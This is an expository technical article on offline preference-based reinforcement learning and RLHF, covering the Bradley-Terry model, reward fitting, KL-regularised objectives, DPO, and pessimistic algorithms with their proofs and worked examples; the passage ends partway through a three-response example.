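# Offline preference-based reinforcement learning: provable algorithms and RLHF in practice

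## Learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system uses a numerical reward to learn which actions to take. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that reward down. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons instead, because people who could not grade essays consistently on a scale of 0 to 100 can usually still pick the better of two. In the offline version, the comparisons are collected beforehand and the learner cannot add to them. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used to train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

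Two bodies of work address the problem, and they overlap only partly. Theorists prove that particular algorithms find a good policy from a limited number of comparisons. Engineers train language models with simpler methods, whose guarantees are weaker or rest on assumptions that real data rarely satisfy. Both start from the same few definitions.

### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model takes a prompt $x$ and writes a response $y$ token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). It draws each token at random from a distribution it has just computed, so every possible response has some probability of appearing, $\pi(y\mid x)$. The function $\pi$ is the policy: the model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. A preference dataset is a fixed list

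$$\mathcal D=\{(x_i,\;y_i^{w},\;y_i^{l})\}_{i=1}^{n},$$

where $y^w$ is the response that the annotator preferred and $y^l$ the one that lost.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, give the usual account of how comparisons are collected. Someone draws a prompt from a distribution $\rho$, samples two responses independently from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and asks a person which is better. The reference policy is the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Collection varies more in practice. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, labellers ranked several responses at once, and the developers split each ranking of $K$ responses into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise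 or K-wise Comparisons*). Some projects replace the human labeller with another AI model.

Getting from labels to rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, annotators prefer each one half the time. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, they prefer it 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. The size of the gap can therefore be estimated from how often annotators prefer the worse response. If they always agreed, their labels would show which response has the higher reward, but not by how much.

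The formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding a number $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt $x$ changes no probabilities. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether one prompt's answers are better than another's. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) removes the ambiguity in $c(x)$ by measuring rewards against a calibration policy. The preference model also puts all responses to a prompt on one scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

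### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is a separate network, fitted to the preference dataset, that gives each response a score. The standard fit is maximum likelihood: choose the reward function under which the observed labels were most probable. Under Bradley-Terry this amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal L(r)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{w})-r(x_i,y_i^{l})\big),$$

which is ordinary logistic classification applied to score differences. Each step of training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, and the push is strongest where the current scores order the pair wrongly.

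In practice, the reward network is usually a copy of the language model with an extra linear layer that outputs a number. For their proofs, Zhu and colleagues assume a simpler, linear reward, $r_\theta(x,y)=\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle$, where the feature vector $\phi$ of dimension $d$ is known and frozen, and fit only the weights $\theta$. This corresponds to training only the last layer of the network. They note that in InstructGPT the features also changed during reward training.

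Suppose annotators compare one pair of responses $m$ times and the first wins $k$ times. If nothing else constrains the two scores, the likelihood is highest when the predicted win rate equals the observed one, which gives a score difference of $\log\frac{k}{m-k}$. If one response wins every time, the likelihood has no finite maximum, and further optimization keeps increasing the score difference. This always happens when annotators compare a pair only once, which is normal in free-text datasets. Theorists prevent this unbounded growth by bounding the weights, $\|\theta\|\le B$. Sharing features across many responses also helps, because evidence about one pair then constrains the scores of others.

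### The KL-regularised objective and its optimum

With scores in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy towards whichever response scores highest. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why almost nobody does quite that. The maximiser of a reward is typically deterministic, one response per prompt, and a generative model should stay varied and fluent. Their example is a reward for safety, whose maximiser tends to decline every question. Besides, the fitted reward has errors, and hard optimisation finds them. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

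$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses that $\pi$ itself generates. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ concentrates on responses that were improbable before. The coefficient $\beta>0$ sets the price. (Some papers write $\eta$ for it.)

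Training uses the fitted reward as $r$ in this formula, while theorists evaluate the resulting policy with the true reward. Theorists also differ in what they measure. Zhu and colleagues measure the loss in plain reward from a greedy policy, Xiong and colleagues measure the loss in $J$, which includes the penalty, and *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) collects data with the regularised policy but evaluates only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. Two guarantees with similar-looking rates may therefore bound different quantities.

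The objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

For any policy $\pi$, writing $r$ as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and collecting the logarithms gives

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

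The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

The formula multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e\approx2.7$ when $\beta=1$, and by a factor of about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$. A response that the reference policy never produces stays at probability zero, however high its reward. The arbitrary shift $c(x)$ cancels because it scales the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor.

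Computing the formula directly is infeasible for a language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are around $10^{470}$ responses of length 100. The original form of RLHF approximates the optimum with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores each one as $\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, and shifts probability towards those that scored higher than expected. Besides the policy, PPO requires a reward model, a reference model and a value network that predicts scores, each of which can be as large as the language model.

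### From the optimum to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip most of that machinery, which they published in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO for short. Their idea was to read the closed-form optimum backwards. It normally yields a policy from a reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward instead gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

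The intractable $Z(x)$ is still there. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting, the term drops out:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big).$$

This expresses the probability of a label through the optimal policy alone. What remains is to put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and fit it to the dataset by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model:

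$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^{w}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{w}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^{l}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{l}\mid x_i)}\Big).$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$ acts as an implicit reward. For one entry of the dataset, the gradient of the loss is

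$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^{l})-\hat r_\theta(x,y^{w})\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^{w}\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^{l}\mid x)\big].$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the leading example of a direct method, which trains the policy on the comparisons with a classification-style loss and no separate reward model. Gradient descent on this loss raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's. Each pair's gradient has a weight near 1 when the implicit reward ranks the loser far above the winner, and the weight falls toward 0 as the implicit reward ranks the winner further above the loser.

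The algebra is exact, but it starts from an optimum over all possible policies, which a network with finitely many weights has to be able to represent. This is an instance of the assumption that theorists call realisability. The derivation also makes it easy to miss that PPO-based RLHF evaluates its KL penalty on responses the current policy generates, while DPO's loss contains only the probabilities of responses in the dataset. How the remaining probability is distributed depends on how the network generalises and on the requirement that all probabilities sum to one.

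### What "offline" means

Writers on the subject use the word "offline" for at least three restrictions, and a good deal of confusion comes from switching between them.

| Restriction | What the learner lacks | What it can still do | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | New human judgements | Sample fresh responses and score them with a fitted reward model | PPO-based RLHF |
| Fixed labels and responses | New judgements and new responses | Fit the policy to the recorded pairs | DPO |
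| No environment | New judgements and any chance to try an action | Learn from recorded behaviour | Robot control from logged data |

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) classifies methods by how developers obtain the reward model's data, so it counts InstructGPT as offline. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) classifies them by the responses used in policy training, so it counts the original RLHF procedure as online and DPO as offline. Both classifications are valid. Xiong and colleagues call learning offline when there is no further interaction with the human, so they can consistently use the term "offline PPO" even though PPO generates new responses during training. The meaning of a claim that online training beats offline training therefore depends on which comparison the experimenters ran, because new human labels and fresh responses under old labels are different remedies with very different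 costs.

The no-environment restriction comes from control problems, where an annotator might watch two recordings of a robot arm and pick the better one. Zhu and colleagues analyse such data by applying Bradley-Terry to the total reward of each trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions. To score a new policy with a reward fitted from the recordings, a learner must predict which states the new actions would lead to, and without the robot it can only estimate this from the recordings.

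Iterative training takes place over several rounds. In each round, developers sample responses from the current policy, get labels for them from people or a fitted preference model, and update the policy on the labeled responses. If the labels come from a model fitted once to the original dataset, the procedure is still offline in the fixed-labels sense.

### Why a response can count as one action

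Reinforcement learning usually works with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current one with that token appended. The reward is zero until the model emits an end-of-sequence token, when the finished response receives its score.

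The transition rule is what makes text special. In a control task it is unknown, perhaps random, and much of the difficulty lies in learning it. Appending a token is deterministic and known in advance. Once the prompt and the sequence of tokens are given, nothing about the outcome remains to be discovered, and the probability of the sequence is simply the product of the token probabilities,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

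The whole response can therefore serve as a single action. *CPGD* (2025) describes both this response-level formulation and the token-level one. At the response level, the state is just the prompt and the episode ends after one step, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main appeal of a contextual bandit is that it requires no exploration of the environment's dynamics. Most proofs about language models use this formulation, although it makes the set of actions astronomically large. The reduction holds only while the model writes all of the text. When a user replies or a program returns the output of a command, the next state again depends on something the learner does not control.

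### Coverage and pessimism

For text, then, the reward is the unknown, and a fixed dataset gives only limited information about it. A fitted reward is reliable for responses similar to those compared in the data and much less reliable elsewhere. Coverage is how well the responses in the dataset represent those a given policy would produce, so the same data can cover one policy well and another badly. Each comparison label gives information about the difference in reward between two responses. If two responses were never compared directly, their difference can still be estimated through a third response that was compared with both, but the estimate is only as good as the less reliable of those two comparisons.

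Poor coverage does more harm than ordinary noise. The fitted reward errs in both directions, but a policy trained to maximise it favours responses whose scores are too high. According to Xiong and colleagues, the learned and true rewards usually rise together early in training, while the policy still resembles the one that generated the data. Later, the policy moves to responses that are rare in the data and the two rewards diverge, which is called overoptimisation.

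Theorists' main approach is pessimism. The learner keeps every reward function that explains the labels about as well as the best fit does. It rates each policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it, then chooses the policy with the highest rating. Policies that stick to well-studied responses lose little, since the remaining reward functions nearly agree on those responses. The drawback is that the learner passes over rare responses that are excellent. A learner that can still collect labels has reason to try uncertain responses instead, since new labels will correct its mistakes. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise pairs optimism with online learning and pessimism with offline learning, and calls implementing them for language-model policies an open area of research. The KL penalty also encourages caution, but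 it measures distance from the reference policy, regardless of how many comparisons support a score.

### A three-response example

Suppose there is one prompt and only three possible responses.

| Response | True reward | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 |

The dataset holds 101 comparisons. In 100 of them, annotators compared A with B and chose A 73 times, which is almost exactly the rate that Bradley-Terry predicts for a reward gap of 1. In the other, an annotator chose C over B, even though B's reward is 2 higher and C had a probability of only $\sigma(-2)\approx0.12$ of winning. Nobody compared A with C, so the dataset relates them only through B, using that one misleading label.

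The learner sees the labels and the reference probabilities, but not the true rewards. The best response, A, is among the well-covered ones, so the data suffice for a good policy, but a maximum-likelihood fit does not discount C's win for resting on a single comparison. The set-up resembles an instance that Zhu and colleagues constructed for a proof, with $n-1$ comparisons of one pair of actions and one comparison of another. As here, $n$ can grow without limit while the second pair still has only one label.

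## Proofs for pessimistic algorithms

In the three-response example, one misleading label is enough to make response C look best, and more comparisons of A with B would not correct the error. Zhu and colleagues proved that this kind of failure can happen, and that a pessimistic learner avoids it when the reward is linear in known features. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to general classes of reward functions with an algorithm called FREEHAND. Neither proof includes a KL penalty, so the policies in these theorems can put all their probability on one response.

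### The error bound for maximum likelihood

When the reward is linear, a label depends on the two responses only through the difference between their feature vectors, $z_i=\phi(x_i,y_i^w)-\phi(x_i,y_i^l)$. Zhu and colleagues collect these differences in a matrix $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}=\frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$ and prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

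$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}.$$

Here $L$ bounds the length of the feature vectors, $B$ bounds the length of the weight vector, $d$ is the number of features, and $C$ is a fixed constant. The small number $\lambda>0$ keeps the matrix invertible. The notation $\|v\|_M$ means $\sqrt{v^\top Mv}$, so when $\lambda$ is close to zero, the left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward gap over the pairs in the dataset.

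The proof bounds the distance between the estimated and true weights. At the true weights, the gradient of the loss is just label noise, of size about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The logistic loss has curvature at least $\gamma$ along the directions in which the compared responses differ, so the noise can shift the minimum by at most about $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$ along those directions.

The printed lemma has $LB$ where the formula above has $2LB$. Its proof gives $2LB$, because two rewards between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by that much. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) reuses the bound for a problem with two groups of annotators and also has the doubled exponent. With $L=B=1$, the correction nearly doubles the bound.

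If the two responses in every pair in the dataset have the same value of some feature, that feature's weight barely affects the left-hand side, so its estimate can be badly wrong while the bound still holds. A greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest fitted reward, may depend on that weight.

### A case where more data does not help

Zhu and colleagues made this concrete with one prompt, four responses and three features. The true weights are $(-1,\;0.1,\;0.9)$.

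| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$, all against $a_2$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | $n$ |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1, against $a_2$ |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Response $a_3$ is better than $a_2$ by 1, so $a_2$ wins their only comparison with probability $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$. When that happens, the fit normally gives the first feature a positive weight. Responses $a_1$ and $a_4$ differ only in the first feature, as do $a_2$ and $a_3$, so the fitted reward ranks $a_1$ above $a_4$ and $a_2$ above $a_3$. The greedy policy then picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1 relative to $a_4$. Averaged over the labels, its loss is at least 0.1 for every $n>1$.

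One step in the printed proof requires $n>500$ to rule out samples in which $a_1$ beats $a_2$ so often that the limit on the weight vector's length forces the first weight below zero. The theorem also holds for smaller samples, because this exception occurs only if $a_1$ wins at least six comparisons and more than 80% of the total, which has a probability of at most about 2%.

The theorem shows that a greedy learner can fail even when the data cover the best response well, because a poorly covered response can still score higher. It does not show that greedy training fails on ordinary data, since maximum likelihood would eventually learn the first weight if the pair $(a_2,a_3)$ kept a fixed share of the comparisons as $n$ grew. But a language model has so many possible responses that an overrated one is probably easy to find.

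### The pessimistic estimator

Zhu and colleagues apply pessimism to the weight vectors that lie within the error bound of $\hat\theta$. For linear rewards, the lowest value that any of them gives a policy has a closed form. Write $\bar\phi_\pi$ for the average feature vector of the responses that $\pi$ produces and $f$ for the right-hand side of the error bound. Then

$$\hat J(\pi)=(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top\hat\theta\;-\;f\cdot\|\bar\phi_\pi-v\|_{(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

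and the learner returns the policy with the highest $\hat J$. The first term is the estimated reward. The second is a penalty, which is large when the policy's average features lie in a direction that few comparisons tested.

The vector $v$ is a reference point, and leaving it out can make the estimator fail. Suppose two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. They differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives no information about the first weight. With $v=0$, the penalty on the response $(1,1)$ grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero, even though the first weight adds the same amount to both rewards and so cannot affect which response is better. Setting $v=(1,0)$ removes the irrelevant feature and keeps the norm in the penalty at or below 1. Zhu and colleagues recommend setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

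The resulting policy loses at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v\|_{(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises the true reward. The last factor measures how well the comparisons cover $\pi^*$. If it stays bounded and $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the loss falls at the rate $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$, and halving it takes four times as many comparisons. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can beat $\sqrt{d/n}$ by more than a constant factor on every problem with a given level of coverage.

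In the four-response case, the penalty on the first weight stays large for every $n$, which rules out $a_1$ and $a_2$ once the confidence set is wide enough. The penalty on the second weight shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Under a linear reward, data can cover a response that never appears in a comparison. Response $a_4$ is an example, because its reward equals the second weight, which is also the reward gap between $a_1$ and $a_2$, and annotators compared those two $n-1$ times.

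Zhu and colleagues simulated this case with $n$ between 10 and 500, running 100 trials at each size. As $n$ grew, the weighted error of the maximum-likelihood fit shrank, but the greedy policy built on that fit remained poor. The pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that InstructGPT's penalty for deviating from the reference policy adds some pessimism, though their theorem does not analyse that penalty.

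### Full rankings compared with pairs

The natural model for rankings like InstructGPT's is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry. The annotator picks the best of the $K$ responses with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then the best of those that remain, and so on down the list. The probability of the full ranking is the product of these choices:

$$P(y_{(1)}\succ\dots\succ y_{(K)}\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\exp r(x,y_{(j)})}{\sum_{k=j}^{K}\exp r(x,y_{(k)})}.$$

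InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into pairs and fitted Bradley-Terry, treating each pair as a separate comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pairwise and full-ranking fits both converge to the true weights, and that both give a good policy when combined with pessimism. Their finite-sample bound is worse for the full-ranking fit by a factor of about $K^2$, which they attribute to a loose analysis. In the limit of large $n$, however, the full-ranking fit has the smaller variance.

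Splitting a ranking into pairs wastes information because the pairs are not independent. An annotator who ranks A above B and B above C has already put A above C, but the split counts this as a third piece of evidence. In simulations with three random features, the full likelihood had a smaller error than the split as $n$ grew, for both $K=4$ and $K=9$, and the advantage was larger for $K=9$. For a developer who only wants a reward model, splitting only makes estimation somewhat less efficient. But a pessimistic learner that treats the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses as 36 independent labels will make its confidence set too small.

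### FREEHAND line by line

The linear theory does not extend easily to neural reward models. Zhu and colleagues also bound the error for smooth nonlinear rewards, but their bound includes a term that does not shrink as $n$ grows. Zhan and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the confidence set directly from the likelihood, which requires no features or matrix.

FREEHAND applies to control tasks as well as text. The learner receives pairs of trajectories $(\tau_i^0,\tau_i^1)$, drawn from distributions $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and a label $o_i$ that marks the preferred trajectory in each pair. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt with its response. The learner also has a class $\mathcal G$ of candidate reward functions, a slack $\zeta$, and a reference distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ over trajectories. Given these inputs, FREEHAND takes three steps.

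1. Fit by maximum likelihood: $\hat r=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal G}\sum_i\log P_r(o_i\mid\tau_i^0,\tau_i^1)$.

2. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of the best:
$$\mathcal R(\mathcal D)=\Big\{r\in\mathcal G:\;\sum_i\log P_r(o_i\mid\tau_i^0,\tau_i^1)\;\ge\;\sum_i\log P_{\hat r}(o_i\mid\tau_i^0,\tau_i^1)-\zeta\Big\}.$$

3. Return the policy with the best worst case:
$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R(\mathcal D)}\Big(\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)]-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big).$$

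For example, a slack of $\zeta=2$ keeps every reward function that makes the observed labels at least $e^{-2}\approx14\%$ as probable as the best fit does.

The subtraction in step 3 has the same purpose as the vector $v$. Shifting a reward function down by a constant does not change its fit to the comparisons. Without the subtraction, the minimum would therefore fall to whatever lower limit the class $\mathcal G$ imposes, and the ranking of policies would depend on that arbitrary limit. Subtracting the reference value cancels the shift. Latham and Moharrami face the same problem when they require a minimum average reward for a protected group. An absolute minimum has no meaning until the zero point of the reward is fixed, but a required improvement over a baseline policy does not depend on the zero point.

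Zhan and colleagues recommend $\mu_{\text{ref}}=\mu_1$, one of the two distributions the data were drawn from. The policy that generated the $\mu_1$ trajectories then scores zero under every reward function, so the worst-case score of $\hat\pi$ is at least zero. If the true reward is in the set, $\hat\pi$ is therefore at least as good as that policy. Estimating the reference value from the recorded trajectories adds an error of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$.

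### Theorem 1 and its factors

Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, FREEHAND's policy satisfies

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{c\;C_r^2\;\kappa^2\;\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $J$ is the true expected reward and $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ is any target policy. The target need not be the best policy. If the data cover the best policy poorly and a slightly worse one well, the theorem still guarantees performance close to the slightly worse one.

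The argument that pessimism makes possible is short. Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the expression in brackets in step 3 and $\underline V(\pi)$ for its minimum over the confidence set. If the true reward $r^*$ belongs to the set, then

$$V_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{tar}})-V_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{tar}})-\underline V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{tar}})-\underline V(\pi_{\text{tar}}).$$

The first inequality holds because the minimum cannot exceed the true value, and the second because $\hat\pi$ maximises the minimum. The final expression does not involve the learned policy, only the amount by which the learner underestimates the target's value. A greedy learner's loss also depends on how much it overestimates the value of the policy it chooses.

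The factor $C_r$ is the concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the data cover the target. For a candidate reward $r$, let $\Delta_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)$ be the true reward gap between two trajectories minus the gap under $r$. Then

$$C_r=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r\in\mathcal G}\frac{\mathbb E_{\tau^0\sim\pi_{\text{tar}},\,\tau^1\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\Delta_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\tau^0\sim\mu_0,\,\tau^1\sim\mu_1}\big[\Delta_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

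The numerator is the amount by which $r$ underestimates the target's value relative to the reference, and the denominator is the typical error of $r$ on pairs like those in the data. The coefficient is large if some reward function in the class predicts the recorded comparisons well but still underestimates the target's relative value. It is zero when the target is the reference. In the linear case, it is no larger than the coverage factor of Zhu and colleagues when both are evaluated on the recorded pairs, so FREEHAND recovers their rate up to logarithmic factors. Nobody can compute $C_r$ in practice, because the formula contains the unknown true reward.

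$\mathcal N$ is a bracketing number, roughly the number of preference models in the class that can be distinguished at a resolution of $1/n$. For linear rewards, $\log\mathcal N$ is about $d$ times a logarithm. For a neural network with billions of parameters, an estimate of $\log\mathcal N$ based on counting weights would exceed the number of examples in most preference datasets, making the bound vacuous. The theorem covers such networks in principle, but it is useful only if the functions they can represent have an effective complexity far below the number of weights.

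The factor $\kappa$ reflects the added difficulty of learning from labels instead of rewards. It is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the link function, which turns a reward gap into a probability. If rewards span a range $R$ and the link is logistic, $\kappa=2+e^{R}+e^{-R}$.

| Reward range | $\kappa$ | $\kappa^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 3 | 22 | 490 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 485 million |

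The growth is exponential because annotators almost always agree about very unequal responses. A reward gap of 5 gives a 99.3% win rate and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%, so it takes many labels to tell them apart. For a loss of at most 0.1 with a range of 5, $C_r=1$ and a logarithmic term of 10, the theorem requires about 23 million comparisons, not counting the unspecified constant $c$. That is probably an overestimate, because the proof uses the link function's smallest slope for every pair. This gives a factor of 150, but the corresponding factor is 4 for two responses with nearly equal rewards.

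Zhan and colleagues also study control tasks in which the learner does not know how actions change the state. For these tasks, their algorithm adds a second confidence set, over transition rules, and the bound gains a term for how well the data cover the states and actions that the target policy visits. Text generation does not need this addition because the effect of appending a token is known.

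### Why the data must cover whole responses

Theorists of ordinary offline reinforcement learning usually measure coverage per step, as the largest ratio of how often the target policy takes an action in a state to how often the data contain that state and action. Zhan and colleagues need a stricter measure, $C_{\text{tr}}$, which is the largest ratio of a whole trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability under $\mu_0$. When $\mu_{\text{ref}}=\mu_1$, the coefficient $C_r$ in the theorem satisfies $C_r^2\le C_{\text{tr}}$.

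They prove that step-by-step coverage is not enough. A simple version of their construction has two decisions, each between actions $a$ and $b$. Half the recorded trajectories are $a$ then $b$ and half are $b$ then $a$, so the data covers both actions at each step. The true reward gives one point either for every $a$ or for every $b$. Every recorded trajectory earns one point under either reward function, so each label is a coin flip whichever one is true. The best policy takes the rewarded action twice and earns 2. Any policy's values under the two reward functions add up to 2, so however much data the learner has, it loses at least 1 on average under one of them.

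Each action appears half the time at each step, so per-step coverage is excellent, with a ratio of 2. But the data never include $a$ twice or $b$ twice. A learner that observed the reward of each step could find the answer after one trajectory. This is the separation that Zhan and colleagues claim between ordinary offline learning and learning from comparisons of whole trajectories, and it holds even though the reward here is a sum over steps.

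Another lower bound concerns the rate. In its main construction, the target trajectory makes up a fraction $1/C$ of the data, and its reward is either slightly above or slightly below that of the alternative. When $C$ is large, only about one comparison in $C/2$ compares the two, so the unavoidable loss is of order $\sqrt{C/n}$. This bound matches Theorem 1 in its dependence on $C_{\text{tr}}$ and $n$, but it does not include $\kappa$, so it leaves open whether the exponential dependence on the reward range is also unavoidable.

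The trajectory ratio can be enormous even when the step ratios are small. If the target policy gives each token of a response 1.1 times the probability that the data-generating policy gave it, the ratio for a 100-token response is $1.1^{100}\approx13{,}800$. At 200 tokens it is about 190 million. Zhan and colleagues state that the trajectory ratio can be $C^H$ over $H$ steps when the step ratio is $C$. In the example in their printed proof, however, a target trajectory is missing from the data, so the trajectory ratio is infinite.

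These figures are worst cases over all possible reward functions. $C_r$ can be much smaller for a reward class that generalises from some responses to others. For example, the data never contain response $a_4$, so its ratio is infinite, but the linear features cover it almost perfectly. For long responses, useful guarantees therefore require either a reward model that generalises in this way or a policy that stays extremely close to the one that generated the data.

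### Comparing single actions

Annotators might instead compare two actions in the same state, judging each by the total reward that would follow if every later action were optimal. For these comparisons, Zhan and colleagues give a simpler algorithm without pessimism. It estimates each action's advantage (its value minus the value of the best action in that state) and always takes the action with the highest estimate.

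The guarantee needs only step-by-step coverage of the optimal policy. $\kappa$ now depends on the range of advantages, which can be far smaller than the range of total rewards in a long task. If the best action also beats every alternative by a clear margin, the number of comparisons needed for a target loss of $\epsilon$ grows like $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. However, the data must include some comparisons with every possible action, and the bound grows with the number of actions. For text, an annotator would have to compare two next tokens while imagining a perfect continuation of each.

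### The three-response example worked out

In the example, annotators chose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons and C over B in the only comparison that involved C. Suppose that the learner knows that rewards lie between 0 and 3, and that $\zeta=2$. Let $a$ and $c$ be the rewards of A and C minus the reward of B. The log-likelihood is

$$73\log\sigma(a)+27\log\sigma(-a)+\log\sigma(c).$$

Maximum likelihood gives $a\approx0.99$. It pushes $c$ as high as the range allows, to 3, and the greedy policy picks C, the worst response.

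For the pessimistic learner, B is the natural reference, since it took part in every comparison.

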